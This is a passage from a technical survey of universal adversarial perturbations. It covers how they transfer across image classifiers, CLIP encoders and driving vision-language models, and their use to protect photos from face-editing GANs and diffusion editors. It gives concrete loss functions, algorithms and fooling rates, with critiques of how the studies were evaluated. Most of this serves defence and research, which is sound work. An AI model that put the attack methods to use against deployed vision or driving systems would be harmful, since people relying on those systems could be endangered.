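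Hashemi and colleagues drew a practical conclusion from their comparison of layers. If networks resemble each other most in the first layer, a pattern that disturbs this layer should transfer best. They train a generator like that of Poursaeed and colleagues, but add a term to its loss:

minimize −α · ℓ − (1 − α) · log ‖A₁(x + v)‖₂

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy, A₁ is the average response of the surrogate's first layer, and α = 0.7 balances the two terms. The second term rewards strong first-layer responses, much like the loss in Fast Feature Fool, though that loss used many layers.

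The table compares the fooling rates with those of the original generator, with a budget of 10.

| Computed on | Tested on | Original generator | With first-layer term |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | VGG-19 | 79.1% | 86.7% |
| VGG-16 | ResNet-152 | 30.3% | 36.3% |
| ResNet-152 | VGG-16 | 70.5% | 86.2% |
| ResNet-152 | VGG-19 | 70.4% | 82.4% |

The extra term helps in all four cases, by 6 to 16 points, but the choice of surrogate matters more. Even with the term, the VGG-16 pattern does poorly on ResNet-152.

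The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gain. With α = 0, leaving only the first-layer term, the patterns fooled even their own surrogates on just 7% of images, no better than noise. Strong first-layer responses therefore don't fool a model by themselves, so the term must work by steering the cross-entropy towards patterns that transfer better. In addition, the similarity measurements used clean images, so they don't show that a pattern disturbs the first layers of two networks in the same way.

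### Vision transformers

All the networks so far are convolutional, meaning that they slide small filters across the image. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches and uses attention to exchange information between them. Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022), in *FG-UAP*, tested transfer between six convolutional networks and three transformers from the DeiT family, again with a budget of 10. Their patterns push the features just before the network's final layer away from those of the clean image. These are some of the fooling rates:

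| Computed on | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 | DeiT-Ti (smallest) | DeiT-B (largest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | *98.4%* | 45.8% | 25.4% | 13.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 86.1% | *95.5%* | 27.5% | 14.4% |
| DeiT-B | 56.7% | 32.7% | 36.8% | *85.6%* |

Patterns computed on convolutional networks hardly affect DeiT-B, while the DeiT-B pattern fools VGG-16 on more than half of the images. Transformers are still vulnerable in the white-box setting, where the pattern computed on DeiT-B fools that same model on 85.6% of the images. But patterns transfer poorly even within the DeiT family, where the highest fooling rate from one model to another is 36.8%.

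*Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021) reports a similar result for ViT, another transformer family. Patterns computed on four convolutional networks succeeded on only 12% to 14% of images when tested on ViTs, and patterns computed on ViTs succeeded on 21% to 46% when tested on convolutional networks. One possible reason is that the two kinds of network rely on different features of the image. Filtering out fine detail lowered the accuracy of convolutional networks faster than that of ViTs.

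The same comparison includes two MLP-Mixers, which process patches with ordinary fully connected layers instead of attention. Every pattern succeeded on at least 95% of images on both Mixers, whichever network it came from. The researchers conclude that Mixers are extremely vulnerable to universal patterns. But a rate that barely depends on the pattern is suspicious, and they list no rate for random noise. If noise also succeeded on 95% of images, the result would not be evidence of transfer. Such a high rate for noise would be surprising, because Mixer-B/16 was more robust than an ordinary ResNet-50 to common corruptions such as noise and blur, but an error in the test setup could produce the same figures.

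### CLIP encoders and large pools of surrogates

Many systems that caption images or answer questions about them use an image encoder from the CLIP family, so a pattern that disturbs these encoders could affect many products. In X-Transfer, Huang and colleagues compute patterns that make an encoder's output for the perturbed image as different as possible from its output for the clean one. They measure the difference with cosine similarity, which works for encoders of any design.

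They draw their surrogates from a pool of up to 64 encoders. Using all of them at every step would be slow, so the software picks a few each time, according to the score

Rᵢ + √(2 · ln n / nᵢ)

Rᵢ is a running average of the similarity for encoder i, and is high if the pattern does not yet fool that encoder. nᵢ is the number of times the software has picked encoder i, and n is the total number of picks. Suppose n is 100. An encoder with R = 0.5 and 40 picks scores 0.5 + 0.48 = 0.98, while one with R = 0.3 and 5 picks scores 0.3 + 1.36 = 1.66. The second encoder seems easier to fool, but the software picks it because it has rarely been tried.

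The researchers tested the patterns on nine encoders outside the pool and eight sets of images, with a budget of 12/255. They defined the success rate as the relative drop in accuracy, so a fall from 60% to 30% counts as 50%.

| Encoders in the pool | Used per step | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 48.4% |
| 16 | 4 | 69.2% |
| 32 | 8 | 73.6% |
| 64 | 16 | 75.6% |

The best earlier pattern in the comparison reached 51.6%. Most of the improvement comes from having a varied pool of encoders, though each doubling of the pool beyond 16 adds less than the one before. The selection rule matters less. With a pool of 16, picking encoders at random gave 66.9%, 2.3 points less than picking them by score. Picking a few at a time mainly saves time. Using one encoder per step did about as well as using all 16, and took 0.3 days on a graphics processor instead of 8.

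The software picked transformers most often because they were the hardest to fool. As with DeiT, patterns from transformer encoders also worked on convolutional ones, but patterns from convolutional encoders worked poorly on transformers.

Results on complete systems vary much more. Huang and colleagues tested the pattern from the largest pool on four models that produce text from images, using two captioning and two question-answering datasets. Scores fell by an average of 38% over the 16 combinations of model and dataset, but the drops ranged from 4% for MiniGPT-4 to 67% for BLIP2, both on the same question-answering dataset. An encoder's weakness carries over to systems built on similar encoders, but the amount of damage depends on the rest of the system.

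### Captioning and driving models

In *CaptionFool*, Parekh (2026) used a universal pattern that changes 7 of an image's 577 patches to make the captioning model BLIP produce a chosen caption for 94% to 96% of images. The test was white-box, so it does not show that the pattern transfers to other models.

Findings on driving models conflict. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025) tested visible patches on simulated billboards and bus shelters against three vision-language models. In the crosswalk scenario, patches succeeded 72% to 84% of the time on the model they were made for and 58% to 72% on the others. The researchers attribute most of the vulnerability to the models' image encoders, which are of similar types. They ran only five trials per combination and scenario.

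Other driving studies found much less transfer. In *Off the Rails* (2026), universal perturbations for four driving planners had almost no effect across planner families and a partial effect within one family. *UniAda* (2026) reports weak transfer between two driving models for all three methods it compares.

*Beyond Crash* (2026) reports a patch that scored 100% on one success measure against a second driving model, in what it calls a black-box test. Both models use a ResNet-34 to process the camera image, so the test has the same limitation as tests between VGG-16 and VGG-19, which are also similar networks. The result is relevant to a car whose software has been updated, but it is weak evidence about cars with a different image network.

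### Judging a transfer claim

A transfer claim is only as good as the test behind it. A sound test has the following features:

1. **Unlike test models.** The average should leave out the surrogates and their close relatives, including fine-tuned copies and models with the same image encoder. For a pattern computed on convolutional networks, at least one test model should be a transformer.
2. **Equal budgets and measures.** A cap of 12/255 allows changes 20% larger than a cap of 10/255. A relative drop in accuracy is not a fooling rate, and a ratio can mislead too. Fernandez and colleagues divide a patch's success on the new model by its success on its own. One patch scores 0.91 because it succeeds 65% of the time on the new model and 72% on its own. Another succeeds more often on its new model, 69% of the time, but scores only 0.81 because it reaches 84% on its own.
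3. **A random-noise baseline.** Each test model needs its own noise test with the same cap. The noise should move every pixel value by the full amount, up or down at random, since noise spread evenly between the limits is weaker than a pattern that uses its whole budget.
4. **Fresh runs of competing methods.** Published results for the same method vary widely, so competing methods should run on the same copies of the models.
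5. **A rate for every model.** An average can hide a model on which the pattern barely works.

The results of Ye and colleagues show how much the last point matters. On the eight networks other than its own, the VGG-16 pattern averages 44.2% and the DeiT-B pattern 43.5%, but the VGG-16 average includes 93.5% on VGG-19. The VGG-16 pattern's lowest rate is 13.8%, on DeiT-B, while the DeiT-B pattern's lowest is 32.7%, on ResNet-152. DeiT-B is therefore the safer surrogate when the target model is unknown.

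## From classifiers to image generators: protecting faces from GAN-based editing

A face editor returns a picture, so there is no label for a pattern to change. Someone who fools a classifier is attacking another person's model, but here the owner of a photo adds the pattern to stop a forger from editing the photo, though papers still call the owner's method an "attack".

The owner has to protect the photo before the forger gets it and cannot change it afterwards. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Adversarial Perturbation Injection for Generalizable Defense Against Facial Manipulations*, assume that the forger can pick any editor and can resize, compress or blur the photo first. They also assume that the forger has only the protected copy, because a clean copy would make the protection pointless.

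Early work on face protection dealt with generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN trains a generator, which makes images, against a discriminator, which learns to distinguish them from real ones. In a GAN-based face editor, the generator takes a photo and an instruction, such as "blond hair", and returns the edited photo in a single pass.

### A distance in place of a label

Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff (2020), in *Disrupting Deepfakes*, look for the pattern η that moves the editor's output as far as possible from what it would have been:

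maximize L( G(x + η), G(x) ), subject to ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the photo, G the editor, ε the budget and L the mean squared difference between two pictures. PGD or its predecessor uses the gradient of L with respect to the pixels to update the pattern. This is a white-box method, since the gradient has to be computed through the editor. The search should start from a small random pattern, because at η = 0 the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero.

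The researchers also tried pushing the output of StarGAN, which edits hair colour, gender and age, towards a fixed picture. After several gradient steps, the output's distance from the normal edit was 0.34 with a black image as the target, 0.69 with a white one and 1.57 with the formula above. The formula's higher distance is unsurprising because it maximizes the same distance used in the comparison. Pushing the output away from the original photo instead gave 1.44 and doesn't require computing the normal edit.

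Ruiz and colleagues count a photo as protected if the distance is at least 0.05. They chose this threshold by looking at distorted StarGAN outputs, where the damage was very noticeable from about that distance. With ε = 0.05, they protected every test photo against StarGAN, but only 35% against GANimation, which changes facial expressions. Doubling ε raised the GANimation figure to 94%.

Some of the average distances exceed 1, so the pixel values must span a wider range than 0 to 1. On the usual scale for such editors, from −1 to 1, a budget of 0.05 is about 6 out of 255, half what it would be on a scale from 0 to 1.

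### One photo and one editor at a time

Each of these patterns protects one photo against one editor, and the owner may not know which edit the forger will choose. Against GANimation, patterns computed for the wrong expression protected 46% of photos. Ruiz and colleagues therefore switched to a different expression at every gradient step. The resulting patterns protected 76% of photos, more than the 69% protected by patterns computed for the right expression.

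Lightly blurring an image before editing it could also make a pattern useless while still producing a good-quality edit. Cycling through different blurs while computing the pattern restored much of the protection.

*Protecting Against Image Translation Deepfakes* (2020), by the same researchers, took a step towards shared patterns. It deals with a black-box setting, where a photo's owner can only send photos to the editing model and see the results. The method first computes patterns for a small set of photos and extracts the components those patterns share. For each new photo, it tries these components before searching pixel by pixel. This cut the number of queries by about 30%, but every photo still needed its own search.

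### How CMUA-Watermark builds a shared pattern

CMUA-Watermark, the cross-model universal watermark of Huang and colleagues, replaces the separate searches with one pattern W for all photos and several editors. For a single editor G and n faces, the objective is

maximize Σᵢ MSE( G(xᵢ), G(xᵢ + W) ), subject to ‖W‖∞ ≤ ε

MSE is the mean squared error, the same measure as L above. The algorithm takes a batch of faces and goes through the editors one after another.

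1. Add the current pattern to each face, run the editor and compute the gradient of the error for each face.
2. Keep only the signs of these gradients and average them over the batch.
3. Use the average for a PGD step with the step size chosen for this editor, and cut the result back to the budget. Repeat for the set number of steps to get a pattern P.
4. Blend P into the shared pattern: W_new = α · W + (1 − α) · P, where α is a decay factor between 0 and 1.
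5. Go to the next editor, starting from the new W. After the last editor, take the next batch.

Averaging the signs of the gradients gives every face the same influence. Suppose the gradients for one pixel value are 0.9, −0.1 and −0.2 on three faces. Their average is 0.2, so the mini-batch ascent described earlier would raise the value. The average of their signs is −1/3, so this method lowers the value, which is the right direction for two of the three faces.

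Here is one fusion step for a pattern of four values, with a budget of 6 out of 255, a step size of 2, α = 0.5 and a single PGD step.

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient sign, face 1 | + | − | + | − |
| Gradient sign, face 2 | + | + | + | − |
| Gradient sign, face 3 | − | − | + | + |
| Average of the signs | 0.33 | −0.33 | 1 | −0.33 |
| Current pattern W | 3 | −5 | −2 | 1 |
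| After a step of 2 | 5 | −7 | 0 | −1 |
| P, after the cut to 6 | 5 | −6 | 0 | −1 |
| New W, halfway between W and P | 4 | −5.5 | −1 | 0 |

The blend limits how much one editor can change a pattern that worked on the others. With α = 0.9, W would move only a tenth of the way towards P.

### Searching for the step sizes

PGD discards the size of the gradient, so the step size alone determines how strongly each editor influences the pattern. Equal step sizes don't give equal protection, because some editors are much harder to disrupt than others.

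Huang and colleagues find the step sizes with a search algorithm called the tree-structured Parzen estimator. Each trial computes a pattern with one set of step sizes and records its success rate. To choose the next set, the algorithm divides the past trials into better and worse ones, estimates which step sizes are typical of each group, and picks sizes that are much more typical of the better group. They run up to 1,000 trials, with batches of 16 faces to save time, then compute the final pattern with the best step sizes and batches of 64.

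The paper's analysis of the step sizes doesn't quite fit its algorithm. In the analysis, each blend shrinks the earlier editors' contributions by a factor of α, so with α = 0.5 the first of four editors would count an eighth as much as the last. In the algorithm, P already contains W, as in the table above, so blending scales down only the newest step. Anyone rebuilding the method should check the blending step in the released code.

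### Results on four editors

The experiment used four editors and 128 training faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos. StarGAN and AGGAN change hair colour, gender and age, AttGAN handles up to fourteen attributes, and HiSD adds glasses. The test covered all 19,962 photos in CelebA's test set, including the 128 training faces, which make up less than 1% of it.

The last two columns show how many edited faces passed a liveness detector, software that is meant to reject fake faces.

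| Editor | Masked distance | Success rate | Passed, photo unprotected | Passed, photo protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | 0.20 | 100.0% | 66.3% | 20.6% |
| AGGAN | 0.13 | 99.9% | 65.9% | 55.5% |
| AttGAN | 0.05 | 87.1% | 55.1% | 28.1% |
| HiSD | 0.11 | 99.9% | 63.3% | 3.9% |

On two other sets of faces, one taken from films, the success rate was at least 94% for every editing model. A pattern made from 128 faces therefore works on many new ones, much as universal patterns for classifiers work on new images.

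Making one perturbation work against several editors is harder than making it work on many faces. The next table shows the CelebA success rates with and without the two main parts of the method.

| Method | StarGAN | AGGAN | AttGAN | HiSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 84.5% | 99.7% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| With fusion only | 27% | 92% | 82.5% | 0% |
| With step-size search only | 99.0% | 100.0% | 20.4% | 5.0% |
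| With both | 100.0% | 99.9% | 87.1% | 99.9% |

Plain PGD disrupts the two editors that are easy to disrupt and has almost no effect on the others. Fusion alone increases the disruption of AttGAN but reduces that of StarGAN. Disrupting HiSD requires both parts of the method.

These are white-box results because, as noted earlier, all four editors also took part in computing the pattern.

### Why a plain average hides small edits

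The success rates depend on a change that Huang and colleagues made to the distance measure. HiSD may alter only the area around the eyes. If the pattern ruins the glasses and leaves the rest of the face alone, the forgery has failed, but the distance averaged over the whole picture barely changes.

Suppose the glasses cover 5% of the picture, and the protected photo's edit differs from the normal edit by 0.4 in this area and by 0.01 elsewhere. The average difference over the whole picture is 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 0.03. This is below the threshold of 0.05, so the photo would count as unprotected.

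The masked distance averages only over pixels that the normal edit changes by more than 0.5. In the example it is 0.4, a clear success. For edits that affect most of the picture, the two distances are similar.

The masked distance ignores damage outside the mask, and its threshold of 0.05 is questionable. Ruiz and colleagues chose that threshold by looking at distortion across whole StarGAN pictures, and Huang and colleagues kept it for the masked area. The edit itself changed every pixel in that area by more than 0.5, so a photo can pass the threshold while much of the edit remains visible. AttGAN's average is right at the threshold, so a slightly stricter one would probably change its success rate considerably.

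### What the liveness detector found

The detector, an open-source program called HyperFAS, gives each face a confidence score. Huang and colleagues count a face as passing if the score is above 0.99. Even without protection, about a third of the edited faces fail, or nearly half for AttGAN.

For AGGAN, the pattern protects 99.9% of photos by the masked distance, but the share of edited faces that pass falls only from 65.9% to 55.5%. Most fakes that passed before would presumably still pass. HiSD has a slightly smaller masked distance than AGGAN, yet its passing rate drops to 3.9%. Evidently, an edited face can differ greatly from the normal edit and still look real.

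A visibly distorted fake can still harm the person in it. Qu, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *ID-Guard* that viewers may still recognize the person, and the picture can then spread as a humiliating image. They therefore include the output of a face-recognition network in their objective, so that the edited face no longer resembles the person. They call ID-Guard a universal framework, but its trained network generates a separate pattern for each photo.

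### Later universal patterns

*Feature Extraction Matters More* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) presents FOUND, a method that targets an earlier stage of the editors. It builds on the observation that editors insert the requested change in different ways, but all of them first extract features from the photo. If that step fails, the editor cannot produce a good picture, whatever the edit.

For each batch, FOUND first pushes the combined features of all the editors away from their normal values. It then pushes the final outputs away, as CMUA-Watermark does. It needs no step-size search and took 0.71 hours on one graphics card, while CMUA-Watermark took more than seven hours on three. Both methods used 128 training faces and the same four editors.

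On CelebA, the average success rate rose only from 96.5% to 98.6%. Attacking the features alone gave 95.7%. Ruiz and colleagues had found that attacking StarGAN's output distorted it more than attacking any of its inner layers, but their attack had to disrupt only one editor. Features may be the better target when one pattern has to disrupt several editors.

The liveness results are more mixed than the success rates. Tang and colleagues ran both patterns through the same detector:

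| Editor | Unprotected | CMUA-Watermark | FOUND |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | 67.2% | 14.4% | 0.0% |
| AGGAN | 67.8% | 44.6% | 19.7% |
| AttGAN | 61.0% | 26.4% | 33.9% |
| HiSD | 65.2% | 10.1% | 38.0% |

FOUND largely fixes the weakness on AGGAN but does much worse on HiSD. The average drop is almost the same, at 41 points for CMUA-Watermark and 42 for FOUND.

FOUND adds up the gradients from the different editors, which protected 67% of photos against AttGAN in a test without the feature stage. Adding up the losses and then taking the gradient protected almost none. The two methods are equivalent under the published formulas, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. The code must therefore differ from the formulas, perhaps by rescaling each gradient before adding it.

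Tang and colleagues also tested the patterns on StarGAN-v2, an editor they had not used to compute them. At the normal budget, the patterns all lost most of their effect. The version of FOUND that attacks only features did best at almost every budget, and the full version gained less from larger budgets than CMUA-Watermark did. Tuning a pattern to the outputs of four editors seems to make it less effective against a fifth.

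One response is to update the pattern when a new editor appears. *Scalable Universal Adversarial Watermark Defending Against Facial Forgery* (Qiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) extends an existing watermark to a new editor while keeping it effective against the original editors, without needing access to them. The updated watermark can help protect future photos, but copies already online keep the old pattern.

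### Retraining an editor on protected faces

A forger can also weaken the protection by retraining a known editor on protected photos. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Active Defense Persistence*, retrained the four editors on CelebA photos that all carried the pattern. CMUA-Watermark's average success rate fell from 96.7% to 79.1%, and FOUND's from 97.6% to 70.4%. A shared pattern makes such retraining easier because every protected photo is an example of the same disturbance.

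Their own universal pattern also disrupts face detectors, which forgers use to find and crop faces for training. It reduced one detector's F1 score, which accounts for both missed faces and false alarms, from 1.00 to 0.23, but reduced another detector's score only from 0.99 to 0.77. Two editing models retrained on the resulting data produced worse pictures than before, even from clean photos.

This is encouraging, but the forger in the test had only protected photos to train on. A real forger could add unprotected ones, crop the faces by hand or switch to a detector that still works. If the retrained editor worked poorly, the forger could go back to the original editor, which the pattern would still disrupt.

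### Face swapping and newer generators

A face swapper puts the face from one photo onto the person in another. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) recomputed CMUA-Watermark for face swappers and tested it on face swappers that were not used to compute it. The protection counted as successful when a face-recognition network no longer ranked the face's owner first among 1,000 people. CMUA-Watermark's success rate was 15.7%, compared with 1.6% without protection, 1.8% for an older universal pattern and 37.5% for the per-image method from *Disrupting Deepfakes*.

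Lyu and colleagues use face-recognition networks, rather than whole face swappers, as surrogates. Face swappers need such a network to capture a person's identity, and these networks vary less than whole face swappers do. The method also slightly changes the photo's lighting. It did better than all eight earlier methods in their comparison, but it computes its changes separately for each photo.

Diffusion models are a larger gap, since all nine earlier face protections that Li and colleagues list were designed for GANs. The more recent *Safeguarding Facial Identity against Diffusion-based Face Swapping via Cascading Pathway Disruption* (2026) is mainly about diffusion models and uses two GAN-based face swappers as an additional test.

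The high success rates in this section are therefore weak evidence about current generators. They come from small editors published between 2018 and 2021, with weights that the owner of a photo could download. Such an editor gives the same output for the same photo and instruction, so the distance between the protected photo's edit and the normal edit is well defined. A diffusion model's output varies with the starting noise, and computing the gradient through its many denoising steps takes a lot of computation. Averaging over many faces and balancing several models would still make sense for diffusion models, but the pattern needs a different target inside the model.

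## Where a perturbation can disrupt a diffusion model

A protective pattern can disrupt a diffusion-based editor at the encoder, the denoiser or the attention layers, and each requires a different loss. The methods that established these losses compute a new pattern for every image, mostly with PGD and full access to the model.

### Moving the image's code

Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, present PhotoGuard, which has two ways of protecting a photo x. The simpler one, the encoder attack, looks for a pattern η that gives the photo nearly the same code as a target image y:

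minimize ‖Enc(x + η) − Enc(y)‖₂², subject to ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε

Enc is the encoder, and y can be a plain grey image. The protected photo looks almost unchanged to people, but the denoiser receives a code close to that of a grey image, so it has little information about the original.

The prompt still affects the edit, however. In one example, the photo shows two men watching tennis, and the prompt asks for two men at a wedding. The edit of the protected photo had visible flaws but still showed men in wedding suits. PhotoGuard's second method, the diffusion attack, therefore pushes the editor's final output, rather than the code, towards the target image. In the same example, the suits disappeared. Computing the gradient through all the denoising steps took more memory than a 40-gigabyte graphics card has, so the researchers used only a few steps.

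They tested both methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a cap of 16/255. The table shows how similar the edits of protected photos were to the edits of the originals, averaged over 60 edits. Lower values mean stronger protection.

| Added to the photo | SSIM | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise of the same size | 0.75 | 19.2 |
| Encoder attack | 0.58 | 14.9 |
| Diffusion attack | 0.50 | 13.6 |

The two edits in each pair used the same starting noise, so the noise does not explain the differences between them. But the researchers chose that noise by searching for one that gave a realistic edit of the original photo. A forger would search for noise that works on the protected photo, and this test does not show how often that would succeed.

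Anyone rebuilding PhotoGuard should follow the formula rather than the published pseudocode. At each step, the pseudocode subtracts the whole accumulated pattern from the already altered image. With steps of 2, a pixel value that always moves in the same direction would move by 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 = 20 after four steps, beyond the cap of 16.

A grey target is less suitable for artists, who mainly want to stop a model from copying their style. According to *Glaze* (2023), which describes a protection tool for artists, PhotoGuard's approach wastes the budget on shifting features such as objects and their positions. Glaze focuses on style in three steps:

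1. Choose a target style that differs clearly from the artist's own.
2. Use an image generator to repaint the artwork in that style while keeping its content.
3. Compute a pattern that moves the artwork's features towards those of the repainted version.

The loss for the third step is

minimize ‖Φ(x + η) − Φ(x_T)‖₂² + α · max(LPIPS − p, 0)

Φ extracts the image features that the generator uses, and x_T is the repainted artwork. Since x and x_T have the same subject and layout, their features should differ mainly in style. The second term replaces the usual cap on pixel changes. It penalizes the pattern only if the visible change, measured by LPIPS, exceeds p = 0.05, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

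The researchers trained models to imitate individual artists and asked other artists to judge the results. With Stable Diffusion, these judges rated the protection successful over 93% of the time, compared with under 5% when the training images were unprotected.

### Raising the denoiser's error

AdvDM, from Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, does not need a target image. It makes the denoiser's predictions worse:

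maximize the average over t and g of ‖g − ĝ(zₜ, t)‖₂²

Here zₜ is the code of x + η blended with noise g at step t, and ĝ is the denoiser's prediction of that noise. Training makes the prediction error small for ordinary pictures, so a large error means the protected picture no longer fits what the model has learned. AdvDM can't compute the average over all possible noise, so it draws a new t and g for every gradient step.

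The main test used textual inversion, a form of personalization that searches for a new word vector that makes the model reproduce the subject of a few pictures, without changing the model's weights. On photos of aeroplanes, perturbations capped at 8/255 raised the FID between generated and real images from 54 to 186. Precision, the share of generated images that resemble the real ones, fell from 0.66 to 0.04. With a cap of 2/255, the FID hardly changed, but precision still fell to 0.30. The FID also rose with the number of gradient steps, from 123 after 10 steps to 186 after 40, but only to 212 after 1,000.

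### Why personalization is a different problem

Unlike editing, personalization can change the weights of the model that the pattern was meant to disrupt. DreamBooth, a popular method, fine-tunes the denoiser on a few photos of a person and links that person to a rare word such as "sks". This training reduces the same prediction error that AdvDM increases, so it can undo part of the protection.

Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, build the later training into the objective:

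maximize Σᵢ ℓ(θ\*, xᵢ), where θ\* minimizes Σᵢ ℓ_DB(θ, xᵢ + ηᵢ)

Here ℓ is the denoiser's prediction error, ℓ_DB is DreamBooth's training loss, and θ\* is the set of weights that results from training on the protected photos. The patterns should leave the trained model with a large error on the person's clean photos. Solving this exactly would require a complete fine-tuning run for every candidate set of patterns, so the researchers alternate between training and protection:

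1. Copy the current surrogate model and fine-tune the copy on some clean photos of the person.
2. Use the copy to update the patterns on the photos to be published, raising the prediction error.
3. Discard the copy, fine-tune the surrogate itself on the protected photos and start again.

A simpler version fine-tunes one surrogate on clean photos and keeps it fixed. The researchers compared both versions on 50 people from each of two photo collections. The table shows the share of generated pictures in which a detector found no face, followed by the similarity between the detected faces and the real person's face.

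| Protection | VGGFace2 | CelebA-HQ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% / 0.63 | 10% / 0.68 |
| Fixed surrogate | 56% / 0.33 | 34% / 0.48 |
| Alternating surrogate | 63% / 0.33 | 31% / 0.50 |

Le and colleagues prefer the alternating version, but it does better on one of the two collections and slightly worse on the other. Both versions clearly hinder DreamBooth.

A forger can also weaken protection against personalization by mixing clean photos with the protected ones, which isn't possible when editing a single photo. On VGGFace2, with four training photos, the share of generated pictures without a detectable face fell from 63% to 50% when one photo was clean, to 29% with two, and to 8% with three, almost the same as with no protection.

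### Combining the two losses

DreamBooth normally leaves the encoder unchanged, because the denoiser depends on codes of the kind it was trained on. A pattern aimed at the encoder should therefore survive fine-tuning better than one aimed at the denoiser. Liang and Wu (2023), in *Mist*, tested this and also combined the losses:

maximize w · (denoiser error) − ‖Enc(x + η) − Enc(y)‖₂

The weight w balances the two. The table gives FID and precision for models personalized on Van Gogh paintings, with the perturbation capped at 17/255. High FID and low precision mean strong protection.

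| Loss | Textual inversion | DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 238 / 0.90 | 274 / 0.88 |
| Encoder only | 419 / 0.04 | 393 / 0.26 |
| Denoiser only | 466 / 0.02 | 376 / 0.38 |
| Both, with w = 10,000 | 371 / 0.22 | 445 / 0.10 |

The denoiser loss is the strongest against textual inversion, where the weights stay fixed, and the weakest against DreamBooth, where they change, which fits the explanation. The combined loss is less versatile than Liang and Wu suggest, because at its default weight it is the best against DreamBooth but the worst against textual inversion. Results at other weights showed no clear trend. The test used one painter and only 50 generated images per setting, so chance may have affected the results.

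The target image also matters. Against DreamBooth, an encoder loss left a precision of 0.28 with a black target and 0 with a photo of a building. Liang and Wu recommend targets with strong contrast and sharp edges, though they compared only four images. A blank target like PhotoGuard's may therefore be a poor choice against personalization.

### Breaking the link between words and regions

In *Distraction is All You Need*, Lo, Yeo and colleagues (2024) weaken the cross-attention between the prompt and the picture for one chosen subject. They call this a semantic attack.

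The owner first names the subject, for example "woman". The software adds up the attention maps for this word over all the layers and marks the region M where the total exceeds a threshold. It then looks for a pattern that lowers the word's attention in that region:

minimize Σ Aⱼ(x + η, c), summed over the locations j in M

Here c is the chosen word and Aⱼ is its total attention at location j. If the loss is low, the model no longer connects the word with the woman in the photo, and an edit that depends on finding her goes wrong.

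Attention depends on how much noise the code contains, so at every update the method computes the gradient at ten noise levels and averages the results. Each gradient passes through the denoiser only once, so the method uses much less memory than PhotoGuard's diffusion attack.

Restricting the pattern to one region helps against inpainting, where a forger keeps a person and replaces everything around them, including any pattern in the background. But the image's owner has to guess which parts a forger will keep. A later method, *Dual Attention Guided Defense Against Malicious Edits* (2025), changes the attention both inside and outside the region that matches the text.

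### Editors that take the photo as a reference

Many newer editors, including FLUX.1 Kontext, FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit, use a transformer as the denoiser. They split the data into units called tokens and process three groups together: the words of the prompt, the patches of the reference photo and the patches of the new picture. The new picture, or canvas, starts as pure noise. At every step, each canvas token draws information from all three groups, with attention weights that sum to one. These editors can place a person in a new scene from one photo, without fine-tuning.

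Shen, Cui and Yang (2025), in *DeContext as Defense*, first tried the older approach of raising the prediction error on FLUX.1 Kontext. The edits became slightly blurred and differently lit, but the face remained clear. When they instead switched off the attention from canvas to photo inside the model, the output depended only on the prompt. DeContext looks for a pattern that has a similar effect:

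maximize 1 − r

Here r is the average share of attention that canvas tokens give to the photo. The method concentrates on the early denoising steps and the early to middle layers, where the photo has the most influence. Each of the 800 updates draws one of 60 editing prompts, a noise level and fresh noise. Unlike the earlier methods, this one can succeed even if the editor produces a realistic picture, as long as the picture no longer shows the person in the photo.

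### Spreading the attention out

Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026), in *VETO*, object that a little attention may be enough if it falls on the right patches. They make the attention less selective by maximizing its entropy:

maximize −Σ aᵢⱼ · ln aᵢⱼ

Here aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from token i to token j. The sum covers attention in both directions between the canvas and the photo. An example with one canvas token and a photo of four patches shows how this differs from DeContext. The remaining attention goes to the prompt and the canvas.

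| Situation | Weights on the four patches | Total on the photo | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal edit | 0.4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
| Less attention, as in DeContext | 0.1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Spread attention, as in VETO | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.29 |

In the second row, the token still takes information from the right patch. In the third, it receives an even mixture of all four patches, which contains little usable detail. The total attention on the photo has doubled because this entropy is highest when all the attention goes to the photo and is split evenly among the patches.

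VETO also differs from DeContext in how it imitates an edit. It uses an empty prompt, so the owner does not have to guess what a forger will ask for. Its canvas is a noisy version of the protected photo instead of DeContext's pure noise, and the gradient reaches the photo's pixels through this canvas.

Human raters judged edits made with instructions from AnyEdit, a test set with tasks such as adding an object or changing the background. An edit counted as successful if it followed the instruction and preserved the rest of the photo. The researchers ran every method for 100 updates at five budgets and chose the budget for each method that gave the best balance between edit success and visible change. The table gives the success rates, with the chosen budgets out of 255 in brackets.

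| Protection | FLUX.2 | FIBO-Edit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 65.0% |
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 9.3% (16) | 41.3% (32) |
| DeContext | 36.7% (16) | 17.3% (12) |
| VETO | 1.7% (4) | 22.0% (8) |

VETO's result on FLUX.2 is remarkable for such a small budget, but it is white-box, and DeContext did better on FIBO-Edit. PhotoGuard did well on FLUX.2, although Shen and colleagues call earlier protections useless against transformer-based editors.

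The 100 updates put DeContext at a disadvantage because it was designed for 800. In a test on 30 other images, 800 updates at 32/255 lowered edit success on FLUX.2 from 40.0% to 6.7%. The longer run also made the pattern much more visible, raising its LPIPS from 0.21 to 0.51.

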